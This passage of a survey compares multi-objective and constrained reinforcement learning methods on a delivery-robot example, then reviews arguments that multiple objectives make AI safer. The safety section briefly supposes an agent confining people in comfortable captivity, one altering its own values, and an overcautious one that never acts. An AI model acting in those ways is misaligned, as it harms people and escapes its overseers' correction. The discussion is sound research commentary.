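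Abdolmaleki and colleagues confirmed this in a three-action problem. When they multiplied the first objective by 20, a weighted-sum version of the algorithm began to favour it even under weights meant to favour the second, but MO-MPO's choices did not change. On a simulated running humanoid, MO-MPO's hypervolume was 18 per cent higher than the weighted-sum version's with the usual energy penalty, and about 2.7 times as high with one ten times larger.

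Other results were closer. On a version of deep sea treasure, MO-MPO found all ten Pareto-optimal routes and weighted sums found eight, but MO-MPO was tried with 303 settings and weighted sums with 101. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that better-chosen weights would have found all ten. When they trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded human movement, weighted sums achieved a higher hypervolume, but they judged MO-MPO's movements more natural.

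The algorithm still uses Lagrange multipliers, but it no longer puts a weight on each unit of hazard. Each η is the multiplier for a limit on how far the policy may move, and another multiplier restricts the overall change. The operator cannot tell from the influence settings how much hazard will result, and has to measure it after training. Covering the Pareto front also means training a new policy for each setting, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge is resource-intensive.

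Supporters of limits can reply that a budget need not be known before training. In Sauté RL the budget is part of the starting state, so Sootla and colleagues can draw it at random for each training run and learn one policy for a range of budgets. With fixed routes, such a policy would take Slow for limits below 5, Middle from 5 up to 8, and Fast from 8 upwards. These three are the only Pareto-optimal routes, so the operator can pick any of them by stating a limit on the day.

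Some limits are also easier to state than any preference. Kalweit and colleagues could write their comfort rule as a limit of two lane changes in ten seconds. To express it as a penalty, they would have had to work out how much speed a lane change is worth and set a discount factor that matched ten seconds. The choice between a limit and a trade-off therefore depends largely on the quantity. Engineers can copy limits from traffic law, but motor effort has no obvious cut-off, so a trade-off is more natural there.

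### A limit that no policy can meet

Suppose snow raises Slow's hazard cost to 1 while the operator's limit is 0. No route is now within the limit, and the formulations respond in very different ways:

| Formulation | Result for the robot |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fast if k is below 8/7, Slow if it is above |
| Pareto front | All three routes, with their costs |
| Linear programme with an average limit | No solution |
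| Learned multiplier | Slow, if training survives a price that keeps rising |
| Constrained Q-learning | No permitted action |
| Sauté RL with a finite penalty | Fast |
| Strict or thresholded order | Slow |

The result for Sauté RL is the most worrying. Its penalty is the same whenever the budget has run out, regardless of the size of the overspend. If the choice of route is a single step, all three routes incur the same penalty afterwards, so the robot takes the one with the highest delivery reward, which is also the most dangerous. With an infinite penalty, all routes would be equally bad and the method could not rank them.

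Kalweit and colleagues ensure that at least one action is always allowed by treating driving straight as always safe and by giving safety priority when rules conflict. This works in their motorway setting, where a separate controller keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, but not every robot has an action that is always safe.

A strict order always gives an answer, which can be a drawback. Skalse and colleagues also tested a car at a busy intersection, with a reward for reaching its destination and a cost for each collision. None of the algorithms learned to collide less than an agent acting at random, but they still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. For a real car, it would be better to stop the test, and a formulation that reports no solution gives engineers a clearer reason to do so.

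When success is impossible, the hard-constraint methods of the previous section still return a policy, and the units of the goal and safety scores determine how that policy fails. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) divides the requirements into hard ones, which must always hold, and soft ones, which the system may break for a total of at most Q seconds. Its example is a helicopter engine with torque and temperature limits that reduce wear. The pilot may have to exceed these limits briefly in a forced landing.

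Suppose the robot must never hit anyone and should stay out of a cycle lane, but its destination is on the other side of the lane and crossing takes 3 seconds. If both requirements are hard, the task is impossible. With a budget of 3 seconds or more for being in the lane, it becomes possible. The method scores a starting point by

$$W = \min_{\tau}\; \max\left\{\max_{s \le \tau} c_1(s),\;\; c_2(\tau),\;\; T(\tau) - Q,\;\; g(\tau)\right\}$$

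under the best control and the worst disturbance within an assumed range. Here τ is the arrival time, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the hard and soft requirements, T(τ) is the time spent breaking the soft one, and g is the distance to the goal. Zero or negative values mean success, the reverse of the sign convention in the previous section. The soft requirement must hold again on arrival, so the robot cannot finish in the cycle lane.

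The remaining budget is part of the state, as in Sauté RL, so one computation covers every value of Q. It also gives, for each starting point, the smallest budget that makes the task possible. This minimum is 3 seconds for this robot, and it is infinite if the hard requirements alone rule out success. An operator therefore learns how much they would have to raise the limit, which they could not learn from a plain "no solution" or a compromise policy.

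Counting violations makes W jump at some points, which causes trouble for numerical solvers. Mballo and colleagues replace the on-or-off count with a short ramp and prove that, for any positive budget, a suitably adjusted success region never includes a starting point that would fail. They demonstrate the framework on a point-mass landing and a fixed-wing aircraft's emergency descent, both in simulated wind.

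The budget measures how long the system breaks the soft requirement, not how badly, so a second just inside the cycle lane counts as much as a second in the middle of it. The method also needs a model of the system. The budget adds a state variable, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### The safety case for several objectives

Some researchers think multiple objectives would make advanced AI systems safer in general. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, are mainly concerned with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises it hard. An agent that maximises human happiness alone might confine people in comfortable captivity. If it also has to protect their autonomy, that plan scores badly, so each objective limits the harm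 from over-optimising the others. They add that human morality and law have never reduced to one objective, and that even an agent with a single broad goal would have to balance many smaller ones.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argue against the view of Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising one reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. They argue that a single reward cannot account for some aspects of biological and artificial intelligence. Vamplew has also written that developers who build artificial general intelligence with reinforcement learning need a multi-objective approach to have any chance of aligning it with human interests. Hayes and colleagues mention supporting work from biology by Elfwing and Seymour, which suggests that agents may behave more safely if they learn separate values for rewards and punishments.

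The experiments use much smaller systems. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021) treats an agent's side effects as a separate objective and compares several nonlinear ways of combining it with the main task. In one of these, a thresholded order, the agent first limits its side effects and then pursues the task.

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tested a smoother alternative called SFELLA. It gives diminishing credit for gains on each objective and exponentially growing penalties for losses, so a large loss on one objective is very hard to offset with gains on others. SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method on three of four small tasks and performed equally well after training. In a later foraging task, it collected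 more of a new resource with very little loss of the old one.

This is evidence that a strong aversion to losses can work as well as a threshold on small tasks, but the method is sensitive to units. One simple loss-averse function scores a gain of x as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x as $1 - e^{x}$. With the robot's average values, Slow scores about 1.1, Middle −146 and Fast −2,978, so Slow wins. If we measure hazards in units ten times larger, the scores become 1.10, 1.14 and 1.17, and Fast wins. Smith and colleagues list this calibration problem among the open questions. They also concede that more objectives can make an agent harder to predict, that an agent with conflicting values might have an incentive to alter some of them, and that a very cautious agent might never act.

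A commenter on the essay asked whether this is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. It is when the objective is a weighted sum with known weights, as the first section explained and *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes. Smith and colleagues replied that their agent learns a separate value for each objective and combines them only when it chooses an action. That makes the algorithm different but not, by itself, safer, and it risks the kind of interference that Vamplew and colleagues describe.

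The commenter saw two better reasons for keeping the objectives separate: people can inspect the vector of values, and they can change how the agent combines them while it is running. The delivery robot's operator, for example, can see a predicted hazard cost of 8 before a trip on Fast and can raise the weight on hazards near a school. Both benefits depend on accurate predictions and on somebody watching.

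Separate objectives also leave open how strongly to penalise harm. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an agent does nothing if the penalty on its impact is too high, but may still cause serious harm if the penalty is too low. According to the paper, turning the penalty into a satisfactory constraint is an open problem even if the measure of impact is correct.

In the discussion below the essay, one of its authors suggested combining the approaches by sorting the objectives into two groups. Safety objectives would come first in a lexicographic order and performance objectives second, with trade-offs allowed only within each group. For the robot, risks to pedestrians and to cyclists could then offset each other, but no delivery reward could offset either. This keeps the number of ranks small, but the robot would still give up any delivery for the slightest reduction in risk. A threshold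 for the safety group would prevent this, but the operator would again have to specify how much risk is acceptable.
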